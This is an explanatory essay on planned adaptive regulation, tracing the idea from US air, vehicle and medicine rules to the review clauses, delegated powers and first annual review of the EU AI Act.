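# Planned adaptive regulation and its application to AI

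## What planned adaptive regulation is and where the idea came from

Under planned adaptive regulation, a regulator commits in advance to reviewing a rule repeatedly, with the option of revising it each time, and to gathering the evidence for those reviews. The fullest example is the US Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to re-examine its limits on six common air pollutants every five years. Each review starts with a fresh survey of the science, and the EPA then decides whether to tighten, relax or keep the limits. Scholars of risk regulation were using the phrase "planned adaptive regulation" by the start of 2016. They have discussed it for medicines, flood defences and self-driving cars, and more recently for artificial intelligence.

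### Deciding once

In most regulation, by contrast, an agency writes an ex ante impact assessment, which estimates a new rule's benefits, costs and side effects before adoption. It then decides and moves on to the next rule. *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* (Wiener and Bennear, 2019) describes how thoroughly this practice became established in the United States. Congress required environmental impact assessment in 1969, and every president since the 1970s has required a similar exercise for new regulations.

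Studies that Wiener and Bennear cite found that the forecasts both overestimated and underestimated costs, benefits, compliance and the rate of technological change. Some of these errors are misjudgements, but others arise because conditions change after the forecast. Officials alter the rule or how they enforce it, the economy and technology change, and several rules combine in ways that no single assessment covered. Wiener and Bennear quote the economist Michael Greenstone, who observed that the assessment comes "when the least is known".

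The obvious remedy is retrospective review, which assesses what a rule has done once it is in force. Both American parties have supported it for decades, but it has achieved little. Wiener and Bennear partly blame the choice of reviewer. Typically, the agency that issued a rule reviews that one rule, and asks only whether it is still relevant and how to make it cheaper. The agency has the data and the legal power to act, but it also needs its staff for other work, and a candid review may mean criticising its own past work. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) argues more generally that institutions tend to protect a rule even after the evidence has changed, because agreement on a rule is hard to win.

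All this matters more when the thing being regulated changes quickly. The pacing problem is the tendency of science, technology and markets to change faster than the rules that govern them. Winter and Bullock use it in *Radical Optionality* to explain why transformative AI would be hard to regulate. An outdated rule can be too strict as well as too weak. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the report of a London conference held by the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), includes an example from Granger Morgan, an engineer and policy scholar at Carnegie Mellon University. Regulators once required extra metal in cast parts to allow for what engineers did not know about casting. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement is still there. Morgan feared that regulators would repeat the mistake with 3-D-printed metal parts and lose much of the benefit of the new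 method.

### The two conditions

An introductory note in the IRGC report contains the definition that this literature relies on. It has two conditions:

1. The makers of a policy commit, early in its design, to re-evaluate it periodically and to revise it if need be.
2. They also plan, equally early, a systematic way to monitor and synthesise new information for those re-evaluations.

The commitment is only to review the rule, so a review that leaves it unchanged still counts. "Systematic" excludes an agency whose staff merely happen to read new research. The definition doesn't specify how often reviews must take place, who conducts them, or a minimum budget for monitoring. A rule could therefore meet both conditions and still adapt slowly or badly.

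The conditions are joined because of incentives. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, the paper the definition derives from, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) point out that nobody has much reason to study a decision that everyone treats as permanent. Agencies and outside funders direct their research money towards rules that have yet to be written. When everyone knows a review is coming, researchers can expect someone to use their findings. Reviewers also need that research, since without new evidence they are likely to repeat the original argument with the original facts.

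### The search for working examples

Lawrence McCray and Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Arthur Petersen of the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency used the term "planned adaptation" in a paper that appeared online in 2009 and in print in 2010. They began it by asking how often American agencies update old rules in the light of better knowledge.

Since the 1970s, presidents had been ordering agencies to review their existing rules, but almost none of the orders left a public account of results. The exception was a 1992 initiative in which President George H. W. Bush gave agencies 90 days to do the review and required each to file a report. Two government lawyers later summarised the reports, which covered nearly 40 agencies. McCray and colleagues found only eleven candidates in that summary. They got twelve more by asking administrative lawyers, agency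 officials and others for suggestions, and added nine government-wide measures, for a total of 32.

They then checked whether each initiative had happened and had affected the substance of rules, rather than things such as reporting requirements. Over half the list failed this check. Six of the failures were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the authors could not confirm that any agency had kept them. They also could not confirm that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had carried out its plan to ask the public for the "worst three" aviation rules.

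To qualify, a case needed both a prior commitment to fresh review and a way to gather new evidence for it. Some agencies had changed or scrapped rules without seriously trying to find out what effects the rules had, which the authors call "changing without learning". Others had studied their rules but not used the findings to change them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ran an active programme of studies on the effects of past safety rules, but the staff interviewed knew of no case in which anyone had used a study to adjust a rule.

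Five programmes remained:

- the EPA's air quality standards;
- aviation safety, where an independent board investigates accidents;
- the Food and Drug Administration's monitoring of medicines already on sale;
- the National Academies' revisions of recommended nutrient intakes for people;
- the Academies' parallel work on nutrient requirements for animals.

The share of all American rules that follow the practice must be far smaller than five in 32, because the list consisted of initiatives that somebody had already described as reviews. The search was also informal, and McCray and colleagues expected that others might find more cases. The five programmes are a mixed group. Nutrient recommendations are scientific guidance that other bodies turn into rules, and McCray and colleagues call the medicines programme a weak form of the idea. Still, they noticed that the pressure for planned adaptation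 had come from outside the agencies, often from Congress, and that in all five programmes the people who assessed the evidence worked apart from those who decided what to do about it.

### From "planned adaptation" to a choice of instruments

The general idea is older than the survey, but McCray and colleagues added a test that a programme could fail. Daneke (1983), in *An Adaptive‐Learning Approach To Environmental Regulation*, argued that serious reform of environmental regulation should rely more on adaptive learning. Petersen was also involved in a 2008 workshop in Edinburgh, whose report, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Dealing with Uncertain Technological Risks* (2008), was subtitled "Towards a more adaptive regulation of technological risks".

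The change of name came through the IRGC. An earlier IRGC publication, announcing the London conference of 7–8 January 2016, already used the term "planned adaptive risk regulation". Oye and Petersen, two of the survey's three authors, helped to organise the conference as members of its scientific committee, alongside Morgan and Jonathan Wiener. The survey's definition reappeared there, lightly reworded, under the new name. Petersen credited McCray with the idea in the opening session, and Wiener cited the survey in *Risk Regulation and Future Learning* (2017).

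Both the term and the definition existed by the time Lori Bennear and Wiener wrote their working paper, "Adaptive Regulation: Instrument Choice for Policy Learning over Time", dated 12 February 2019. Wiener presented it two days later at a seminar in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the abstract, in Harvard Kennedy School's *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), they complain that people often view regulation as a single decision based on uncertain forecasts, and that old policies can become poorly suited to new conditions. They propose treating the remedy as a problem of instrument choice. Economists and lawyers normally use that phrase for selecting a policy tool such as a tax, a tradable permit or a technical standard, but Bennear and Wiener apply it to ways of learning. They list responses to crises, learning from variation, experiments, retrospective review, ongoing periodic review, adaptive licensing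 (approval of a product in stages as evidence builds up) and planned adaptive regulation.

Bennear and Wiener aimed to develop a framework for choosing among these. It would cover how often to review, how wide and severe the impacts are, who decides, whether adjustments are automatic or left to officials' discretion, and how all this affects the politics of regulation. In their survey, McCray and colleagues had asked whether a programme qualified as planned adaptive regulation. Bennear and Wiener instead treated it as one option among several, some of them simpler, so that a regulator could ask whether a given risk justifies the extra effort.

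Wiener's curriculum vitae of February 2026 still lists the paper as a working draft, with the subtitle "A Framework for Policy Learning over Time" (Wiener 2026). The same authors published a shorter essay, "Built to Learn: From Static to Adaptive Environmental Policy", in a 2019 Yale University Press collection edited by Daniel Esty.

Wiener has since taken a bolder position. In *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), he and Arden Rowell recommend adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies, including AI, because regulators start with little information and the technologies keep changing. McCray and colleagues had more tentatively suggested that planned adaptation might be best used selectively, where the facts are very uncertain or the stakes very large. Many emerging technologies would meet that description, so the two positions differ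 less than they seem to.

### Neighbouring ideas

The practice closest to planned adaptive regulation is a single retrospective review. *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021), an essay by Bennear and Wiener in The Regulatory Review, proposes making such reviews periodic so that they become more consistent and rules are updated more regularly. Periodic review adds repetition but not necessarily a plan to collect data, which is presumably why the 2019 menu lists it separately from planned adaptive regulation. How much this difference matters depends on the purpose of the review. In the journal version of their earlier paper, Bennear and Wiener (2021) distinguish checking whether a rule is still relevant, improving the rule, and learning how to regulate better. A single review using whatever data are available may be enough to identify an obsolete rule, but it is a poor way to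 learn how to regulate better.

Adaptive management comes from environmental law and the management of natural resources. Biber (2013), in *Adaptive Management*, describes it as "learning by doing". Ideally, managers try different policies for a resource in different places at the same time and compare the results. A forest or fishery manager who does this is mostly adjusting their own conduct, whereas a regulator who adapts a rule changes what other people must do and has to follow the procedures that protect them. Biber warns against rewriting environmental law wholesale to make room for adaptive management. Craig and Ruhl (2014) want to free it from some of the constraints of ordinary administrative law, but they think it unsuitable for most agency decisions. Adaptive management and planned adaptive regulation still overlap. The IRGC's own examples of planned adaptive regulation include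 Dutch flood defence, which a resource manager would recognise as adaptive management.

Regulatory experiments produce evidence by treating people or places differently. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, calls variation the key to agency learning. Its *Learning from Regulatory Experience* includes variation between jurisdictions, between periods, and between the firms and people subject to a rule. An experiment can provide evidence for a planned review, but if the agency hasn't committed to reconsidering the rule afterwards, there is no plan for using that evidence, as with the highway safety studies. Planned reviews can also rely on other evidence, as the EPA's do when they use published research on air pollution and health.

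"Future-proof" wording is close to the opposite strategy, because the drafter chooses terms broad enough that nobody should need to amend them. Participants at the London conference mentioned the British offence of cycling without due care, whose meaning can change with culture and technology while the text stays the same. Such wording may work well, but it doesn't commit anyone to reviewing the rule or collecting information about it. A power to revise a rule doesn't commit anyone to reviewing it either. Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* raises this objection to part of the EU's AI Act.

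### Three hard cases

Suppose a legislature passes a rule that lapses after five years unless renewed, but funds no study of its effects. Someone will have to decide in year five whether to renew it, and will face the decision again if each renewal carries a new end date. The rule still doesn't qualify as planned adaptive regulation, because it includes no plan for gathering evidence. Morgan favoured sunset dates as a guard against outdated rules, but the IRGC report adds that a push for research is also needed and is often the weaker part of existing systems. If nobody acts, a sunset clause ends the rule, whereas a missed review ordinarily leaves it in force.

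A rule revised only after a disaster is not planned adaptive regulation, however good the revision, because nobody planned either the review or the evidence. McCray and colleagues call this a "reality bites back" failure. Yet they count American aviation safety as planned adaptation, although accidents drive much of the learning, because the National Transportation Safety Board keeps investigators ready to examine every civil aviation accident, so the capacity to learn exists before the crash. (Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in 1975, in response to a scandal over cargo doors that had failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners.) A strict reading of the IRGC's word "periodic" would exclude this case, since accidents follow no schedule. It seems more sensible to accept a specified event in place of a date, provided that the event obliges someone to investigate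 and to reconsider the rule.

A limit indexed to a published measure, such as a cap on charges that rises each year with consumer prices, has a steady supply of data and changes on schedule, but no one re-evaluates it. Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, an undated set of slides, call this kind of rule "intrinsic" because it adjusts after adoption without the regulator, while "planned" adaptation needs the regulator to act. Their example of an intrinsic rule is the permit reserve in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market among north-eastern US states. The slides are not quite consistent, as one heading treats both kinds as types of planned adaptive regulation. On the IRGC's definition, the indexed cap alone does not qualify, because an outdated formula can keep adjusting the cap for decades. It would qualify if the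 law also required the regulator to re-examine the formula every few years, using evidence collected for that purpose on whether the cap still works.

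## How an adaptive rule is designed, and how such rules have worked

Whoever drafts an adaptive rule must decide what the regulator will measure, what will trigger a review, how often reviews will happen, who will conduct them, and whether the rule then changes by formula or by decision. Regulators of air pollution, cars, floods and medicines have made these choices differently, with mixed results.

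### What to measure and what starts a review

An agency can measure the outcomes it forecast in a rule's impact assessment, so that a later review can compare the forecasts with what happened. Agencies seldom arrange for this. The Mercatus Center's *The Role of Retrospective Analysis and Review in Regulatory Policy* found no new steps for measuring rules' actual effects in the review plans of key American agencies, and suggested designing rules so that their results are easier to measure. It also helps to record how firms comply, because an unexpected method of compliance can make a cost forecast wrong even if everything else in it was right. *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026), a proposal from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, cites a study of thirteen EPA regulations which found that firms complied with nearly 70 per cent of them in ways the agency had not anticipated.

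A date is the simplest trigger and is hard to dispute, but it arrives whether or not anyone has learned anything since the last review. The Dutch flood programme combines dates with measured thresholds. Officials review the safety standards every 12 years and monitor the climate, the economy and new research in between. When a measurement reaches a predefined "signal standard", they start preparing the next long-term option, such as work on a levee. IRGC notes that telling signal from noise is particularly difficult. Thresholds also cover only what someone thought to measure, which is a good reason to keep the fixed date as well.

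Events and complaints can also start a review. Oye told the London conference that regulators often need a clearly defined trigger event before the public will accept a reform. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets affected groups ask a US agency to amend a rule, and McCray and colleagues note that the agency must explain itself if it declines to consider the request. Such petitions help agencies find outdated rules with little effort, though presumably mostly those that well-organised groups object to.

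### How often to review

Bennear and Wiener argue in The Regulatory Review that reviews should be more frequent where conditions change quickly and there is more to learn, and less frequent where reviews are burdensome to the agency or to society. Laws that set a review interval typically include no reason for choosing it over another.

ACUS's *Periodic Retrospective Review* (2021), a recommendation to federal agencies, breaks the question into seven factors. Five of them favour more frequent review:

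- rapid change in the technology, science or industry concerned;
- doubt about the original estimates of costs and benefits;
- changes in the underlying statute;
- complaints, petitions or new evidence from the public;
- trouble in applying the rule, such as poor compliance or defeats in court.

The burden on staff is a reason to review a rule less often, and so are the plans and investments people have made in reliance on it. ACUS does not say how much weight each factor should get, so two sensible agencies could choose different intervals for the same rule.

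ACUS also lets an agency set only the first review date and choose each later date during the preceding review. This suits a technology that changes fast at first and then settles down. It also makes it easy for an agency that dislikes reviews to delay the next one.

### Automatic and discretionary adjustment

Adjustment can be automatic, where a formula fixed in advance changes the rule's requirements, or discretionary, where officials decide after a planned review. Robert Lempert of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described a plan for the Colorado River basin that is closer to the automatic kind. It specifies what managers should do now, which trends to watch, and which further actions to take if those trends worsen. Managers "adapt as planned" and reopen the plan only in predefined circumstances.

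Firms can read a formula in advance, and applying it doesn't depend on an official having the time or courage to act. When revising a rule is left to officials' discretion, they can more easily neglect it. Lempert said that the EPA's process for setting water quality standards looks adaptive on paper, but that the standards do not easily change.

A formula's weakness is that it responds only to the variables its designers chose. Under the 2012 American standards for cars, a manufacturer's target depended on the size of the vehicles it sold. When fuel became cheaper and buyers moved to larger vehicles, the target for the whole fleet loosened without any new decision. The agencies had expected an average equivalent to 54.5 miles per gallon in 2025, but by 2016 they expected between 50 and 52.6. The formula did not address whether cheap fuel justified weaker standards for vehicles of every size,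 which the agencies had left to a discretionary review.

### Who reviews

In their 2021 article, Bennear and Wiener argue that the right reviewer depends on whether the goal is rule relevance, rule improvement or regulatory learning. The usual American arrangement, in which the issuing agency reviews its own rule, suits only what they call a narrow interpretation of rule improvement. Cutting costs is only part of improving a rule, and a reviewer also has to examine the benefits and any unintended harms.

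Regulatory learning also requires reviewing many rules together, because an agency can't tell from a single rule whether its cost forecasts tend to run high. In the working-paper version, Wiener and Bennear add that a single-rule review cannot capture the combined burden of several rules on one industry, or compare policy designs that different agencies have tried. A body that sees many agencies' rules is better placed to do this work. One obvious candidate is the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which already oversees agencies' reviews. Wiener and Bennear recommend new guidance and institutions for learning across agencies.

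An agency's staffing choices also matter. ACUS points out that people who review the same rule each time build up expertise, while new reviewers bring more objectivity. Morgan suggested adding "red teams" who would check a proposed rule, before it took effect, for ways that firms could game it.

### What a review is worth: an illustration

The figures in this example are invented. A risk lasts for two five-year periods and is equally likely to be high or low. A strict rule costs 40 per period and prevents all harm. A lax rule costs nothing, but in each period it allows harm of 100 if the risk is high and 10 if it is low, an average of 55.

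| Policy | First period | Second period (expected) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax throughout | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| Strict throughout | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Strict, then a fully informative review | 40 | 25 | 65 |

A regulator who must decide once should choose the strict rule, which gives a total of 80. Suppose instead that a review after the first period reveals the true risk. If the risk is high, the regulator keeps the strict rule and the second period adds 40. If it is low, the regulator switches to the lax rule and the second period adds 10. The second period then adds 25 on average, so the review lowers the expected total by 15, to 65.

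Real reviews are less informative, and changing a rule is expensive for everyone who has to follow it. Let *q* be the probability that the review reveals the truth, and *S* the cost of changing the rule. The regulator changes the rule only if the risk turns out to be low, which happens half the time, and then saves 30 − *S*. Before its own cost, the review is therefore worth

*q*(15 − 0.5*S*).

With *q* = 0.6 and *S* = 10, that comes to 6, so a review that costs 7 is not worth holding. Once *S* reaches 30, no review is worth holding, however good the evidence.

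The hardest part in practice may be *q*. The strict rule prevents all harm, so during the first period the regulator sees no harm whether the risk is high or low, and gets no evidence about whether the rule is needed. Starting with the lax rule would reveal the risk, but at an average cost of 55 in the first period. The expected total cost would be 80 even if changing the rule were free, which is no better than keeping the strict rule and never reviewing it.

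A limited trial does better. If the regulator relaxes the rule in one tenth of the country, and costs and harms are spread evenly, first-period costs rise by only 1.5 on average. If the trial raises *q* from 0.6 to 1, the value of the review rises from 6 to 10. Laboratory research, or data from places with different rules, could also raise *q* without exposing anyone to extra harm.

### Air quality standards

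Congress wrote the five-year reviews into the Clean Air Act in 1977, as a last-minute detail while reconciling the House and Senate bills. In the process that McCray and colleagues describe, EPA research staff first summarise all the available science on a pollutant's health effects. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a panel of outside specialists, then checks the summary. Once the committee has finished, policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit to the head of the agency.

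The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders. It left its limit on lead in the air unchanged from 1978 to 2008, then cut it tenfold after one such suit. Still, by 2009 it had completed reviews for all six pollutants, relaxing some standards and tightening others. McCray and colleagues suggest that reviewing the standards less often than every five years might be enough, given the pace of the science and the time careful policy review takes.

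Their best evidence that the reviews can change what is regulated, as well as the numerical limits, is particulate matter (fine dust and soot). The EPA at first regulated all suspended particles together. As studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, it switched in 1987 to regulating those under 10 micrometres across, and in 1997 it added limits for those under 2.5. Congress provided much more research money than the EPA asked for, and the National Academies helped guide a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews.

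Few other rules could justify that effort. McCray and colleagues cite figures showing that Clean Air Act rules account for about three quarters of the estimated benefits of all US regulation, and that particulate control accounts for about 90 per cent of the Act's benefits. Morgan considered the push for research a weak point even in this programme. McCray and colleagues also leave open whether the EPA would have rethought the problem as quickly without mandatory reviews, since there is no comparison case.

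Later reviews produced less agreement. The EPA lowered the annual limit on the finest particles from 15 to 12 micrograms per cubic metre in 2012 and kept it there in December 2020. It reopened that decision in 2021 under a new president, and cut the limit to 9 in February 2024. In November 2025, after the presidency changed hands again, the EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the new limit.

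The EPA drew on the same main scientific assessment for its 2020 and 2024 decisions, although it added a supplement of newer studies for the second. Some of the difference between the decisions therefore probably came from how each administration weighed the evidence. The GW Regulatory Studies Center criticises the process for mixing value judgements into the scientific record, where readers cannot easily separate them from the findings.

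### Fuel economy standards

In 2012 the Obama administration set standards for new cars up to model year 2025. By law, the Department of Transportation could fix fuel economy standards for no more than five model years at a time, so its figures for 2022–2025 were provisional. The EPA's matching limits on greenhouse gases were final, but the agency had promised a mid-term review of them, with a decision by April 2018.

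John Graham of Indiana University told the IRGC conference in January 2016 that this review might be politically difficult. Oil cost far less than the agencies had expected in 2012, which put the original comparison of costs and benefits in doubt, because one purpose of the standards was to protect drivers from rising fuel prices.

The planned evidence came in July 2016, when the two agencies and California's air regulator published a long technical assessment. It found that manufacturers could meet the standards mostly with better petrol engines. On 12 January 2017, the EPA decided to keep its limits, more than a year before the deadline and eight days before Donald Trump took office. The new administration reopened the review in March 2017, and in April 2018 the EPA declared the same limits too strict.

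In 2020 the agencies reduced the required improvement from about 5 per cent a year to 1.5 per cent. The Biden administration tightened the standards again in 2021 and 2022. In February 2026, with Trump back in office, the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. The separate fuel economy programme remained in place, but Congress had cut the fine for missing its targets to zero in July 2025. In December 2025 the Department of Transportation proposed lowering the target for model year 2031 from about 50 miles per gallon to 34.5.

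The design of the mid-term review was a good example of planned adaptive regulation, with a deadline and a serious effort to collect evidence. Yet the EPA reached opposite conclusions within 15 months. Fuel was cheap both times, so the change of president seems a much better explanation for the reversal than new evidence.

### Staged approval of medicines in Europe

Medicines regulators face a version of the problem in the worked example, because keeping a new drug off the market prevents harm but also prevents them from learning how it performs in ordinary patients. Under its "adaptive pathways" approach, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) first approves a drug for a small group, such as the patients with the greatest unmet need, and can widen the approval as data come in. IRGC stresses that the standards for judging benefits and risks stay the same, so in principle patients get earlier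 access without laxer approval.

The EMA tried the approach in a pilot from 2014 to 2016. It received 62 applications and selected 18 for detailed discussions with the companies. The pilot tested early planning and advice, so it can't show whether patients ended up better off.

Since 2006 the EU has been able to grant conditional approval to a drug for an urgent need on incomplete data, for one year at a time, if the company agrees to finish specified studies. By the European Medicines Agency's own count, 30 medicines received conditional approval in the first ten years. By the end of that period, 11 had received full approval, typically after about four years; 17 were still conditional; and two had left the market for commercial reasons.

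At the London conference, Hans-Georg Eichler of the EMA said that companies do not always deliver the studies they owe after approval, and that it is then difficult or impossible to withdraw the product. Withdrawal is easier when the study is finished and the result is clear. The EU conditionally approved olaratumab, a treatment for soft tissue sarcoma, in November 2016. The follow-up trial found that patients lived no longer on it than on chemotherapy alone, and the European Commission revoked the approval in July 2019.

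### Ordinary practice in American agencies

All three cases are prominent. Bennear and Wiener studied more ordinary practice for a 2021 report to ACUS. They built a database of periodic reviews across the federal government, collected documents on a sample of them, and interviewed staff at several agencies. They report in The Regulatory Review that at least 20 statutes require a review every set number of years, and at least 20 more require one "periodically" or "from time to time".

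Agencies carry out these reviews inconsistently. Some requirements are ambiguous, some agencies lack staff or expertise, and some delay reviews to spare the affected firms uncertainty. Bennear and Wiener call these findings preliminary and give no completion rate. Their interviews suggested that a review is more likely to happen when a statute specifically requires it at a clear interval and when the agency treats evaluation as continuous work. They count the air quality reviews and the five-yearly Dietary Guidelines for Americans among the most successful, and both have expert advisory committees. At the agencies where reviews worked best, staff gathered data continuously and avoided "a last-minute dash" before the deadline.

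The report helped shape the recommendation with the seven factors, which ACUS adopted on 17 June 2021. ACUS recommends that agencies decide which of their rules deserve periodic review, publish the schedule, and release enough data for outsiders to repeat the analysis. When agencies issue a new rule, they should also decide whether to review it periodically. ACUS accepts that some rules are poor candidates because the need for them is unlikely to change. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) makes clear that its recommendations do not bind agencies.

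*Evidence-First Regulation*, published in September 2026, proposes that an agency put the learning plan in the rule's official record from the start. The agency would sort the questions behind a rule into those it can reasonably estimate now, those it can settle only by observation, and those that depend on values. It would stop refining a forecast once further modelling added little. It would publish what it intends to measure to answer the questions that need observation, and outsiders could criticise this plan during the normal comment period or start collecting their own evidence. It would state the value judgements in a separate table. The proposal's main example is an imaginary rule on auditing high-risk AI systems.

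The GW Regulatory Studies Center says that each component of the plan already exists somewhere in federal practice, but that no current rulemaking combines them. The plan would directly address the shortage of evidence that weakens so many reviews, but it is less clear that the reviews would take place. The review points would be scheduled but not binding. This lets agencies adopt the plan without new legislation, but Bennear and Wiener's interviews suggest that agencies are less likely to carry out a review when no statute specifically requires it.

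## Proposals and laws that apply the idea to AI

The EU's AI Act requires periodic review, unlike the learning plans proposed for American agencies, which are voluntary. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems mainly by use. It bans a few practices, such as most emotion recognition at work, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants.

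### A redesign before adoption

The draft Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 assumed that every AI system had an intended purpose. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, do not fit that assumption, because the same model can help with a medical diagnosis, write a story and produce software. The final Act therefore has a separate chapter for companies that provide such models, with stricter duties for the most capable ones.

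Thibault Schrepel, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, uses this episode to argue that broad wording cannot keep a law up to date. In *Adaptive Regulation* (2026), an article in the European Journal of Risk Regulation, he writes that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 exposed the flaw and that the European Parliament responded with the new chapter.

Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, dates the discovery of the gap earlier. The Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, and other groups pointed it out in a public consultation in August 2021. Slovenia suggested separate treatment that November, while it held the presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. France developed the idea in 2022. Uuk helped shape the provisions and so has a stake in this account, but the dates show that people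 had noticed the problem before ChatGPT.

Schrepel's more important point holds despite the correction. Legislators could replace the framework because they had not yet adopted it. If the Act had already been law, the Commission's powers under it would not have allowed a comparable change.

### What the Act schedules, and who can change it

The text on the European Commission's *Article 112* page, which predates amendments made in July 2026, sets several timetables.

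| What the Commission must review | First due | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices and the list of high-risk uses | Within the yearly cycle that began in August 2024 | Every year |
| The broad areas that contain the high-risk uses, transparency duties, and supervision | 2 August 2028 | Every four years |
| Voluntary codes of conduct for lower-risk systems | 2 August 2028 | Every three years |
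| The Act as a whole | 2 August 2029 | Every four years |
| Enforcement | 2 August 2031 | No repeat specified |

National authorities must give the Commission information for these reviews on request, and its AI Office must work on a method for evaluating risks. On paper, the Act includes both a commitment to review and some provision for gathering evidence.

The European Commission can make certain changes to the AI Act by delegated act, without a full legislative procedure. Its *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first of the annual reviews, explains when it can change the list of high-risk uses. The Commission may add a use if it falls within one of eight areas already in the Act and poses at least as much risk as the uses on the list. It may remove a use that no longer poses a high risk if removal would not reduce overall protection.

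The Commission can also change the Act's training-compute threshold. The Act as adopted presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the most capable group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made the July amendments, lets the Commission keep this power. Its delegated powers run for five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke them at any time.

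Only new legislation can change the list of banned practices, the eight areas, the definition of an AI system or the dates when the main duties begin.

The Commission's review schedule does not match its powers. It must review the bans every year, although it cannot change them. The annual review does not cover the compute threshold, which the Commission can change. Apart from a report on the delegated powers, due by November 2028, the first scheduled occasion to examine the threshold is the general evaluation in 2029. Better algorithms and hardware could make the threshold obsolete well before then. The Commission can update it sooner, but has no earlier deadline for checking whether it needs updating.

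The Act also leaves much of the detail for general-purpose models to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies can follow the code to demonstrate compliance, and revising it does not require amending the Act. Uuk considers this a useful way to adapt the rules, but concedes that critics reasonably ask whether a voluntary code can be relied on for so much.

### The first annual review

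The Commission sent its first annual report to Parliament and the Council in May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. Most of the evidence came from 2025. Officials consulted national governments in May and June of that year and received 547 responses to a public consultation that closed in July. They also examined 3,791 incidents from an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development database that uses AI to collect reports, mostly from the news. The newest incident dated from May 2025, a year before the report appeared.

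Almost half the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and the European Commission judged about 30 per cent worth closer analysis. It found one potential gap in the bans, which did not cover systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent. It proposed no immediate additions to the high-risk list. It marked self-help therapy chatbots, among other systems, for monitoring because most such chatbots fit none of the listed uses.

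Many of the governments consulted thought it was too early to change anything. The bans had applied only since February 2025, the rules for enforcing them would not apply until August 2026, and the high-risk requirements had not yet started to apply. In terms of the earlier worked example, *q* was very low, because reviewers can learn little about how well a rule works before it applies.

Schrepel complained in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) that the EU had no system for continuously monitoring the Act's effects. The Commission describes the Act as providing for "continuous monitoring and revision", but its first review relied on consultations and a database of incident summaries that it admits were often too short to classify properly. It says it will coordinate national and EU monitoring before the next assessment, due in 2026.

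### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, six months before it published the first annual review. The resulting law moves the start of the requirements for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council say they delayed the requirements because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were late.

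The change went through the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament passed it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the requirements would have begun, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The postponement was therefore ordinary politics. Legislators responded to experience of how ready everyone was, and the planned reviews had no visible role in the decision.

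The Commission had originally proposed a more adaptive design. The requirements for the listed uses would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than December 2027. The final law keeps only the fixed date. This makes planning easier for companies, but if the standards are late again, legislators will have to either amend the Act a second time or let the rules be enforced before firms are ready to follow them.

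The same law also bans AI systems for generating child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. The annual review identified the lack of such a ban as a gap, but the timing makes it doubtful that the review led to the ban. Parliament voted less than four weeks after the Commission sent its report, on a bill that had been under negotiation for months. The passage explaining the new bans mentions the Act's review clause but not the report. Reviewers and legislators may both have been reacting to the spread of "nudification" apps.

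### Schrepel's comparison of eight laws

Schrepel's article places the AI Act alongside seven other EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the Chips Act, which supports semiconductor production. It cites Bennear and Wiener's 2019 draft on the need to collect real-time data, but takes its theory mainly from complexity science, the study of systems whose many parts interact in unpredictable ways.

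The study checks each law against 14 criteria in four groups:

- **Monitoring:** whether regulators must collect data on the law's effects, whether companies supply it in real time, and whether computers can process it.
- **Triggers:** whether the law defines indicators for revision, sets a review timetable, and makes review mandatory.
- **Adaptation:** which procedure changes the law, where the Commission can act without new legislation, which parts can change, and whether requirements can become looser as well as stricter.
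- **Institutional learning:** whether a body has the job of proposing changes, who can start a revision, whether reviewers must consult outsiders, and whether they must assess the likely impact of a change.

Most of the laws require some monitoring, and nearly all schedule reviews, typically every three to five years. Other features are rare. Only the Digital Services Act gives regulators near-real-time access to data, and only the Chips Act and the AI Act have a developed set of indicators. Schrepel finds that in all eight laws, only the Commission can start a formal revision.

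The AI Act does comparatively well. Schrepel calls its combination of annual and four-yearly reviews arguably unprecedented in EU digital law. The Act also has the strongest institutions for learning of the eight. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of representatives of the member states, can recommend changes even to the bans. The Act's weaknesses are narrow monitoring duties, little machine-readable reporting, and a definition of "AI system" that the Commission cannot change by delegated act.

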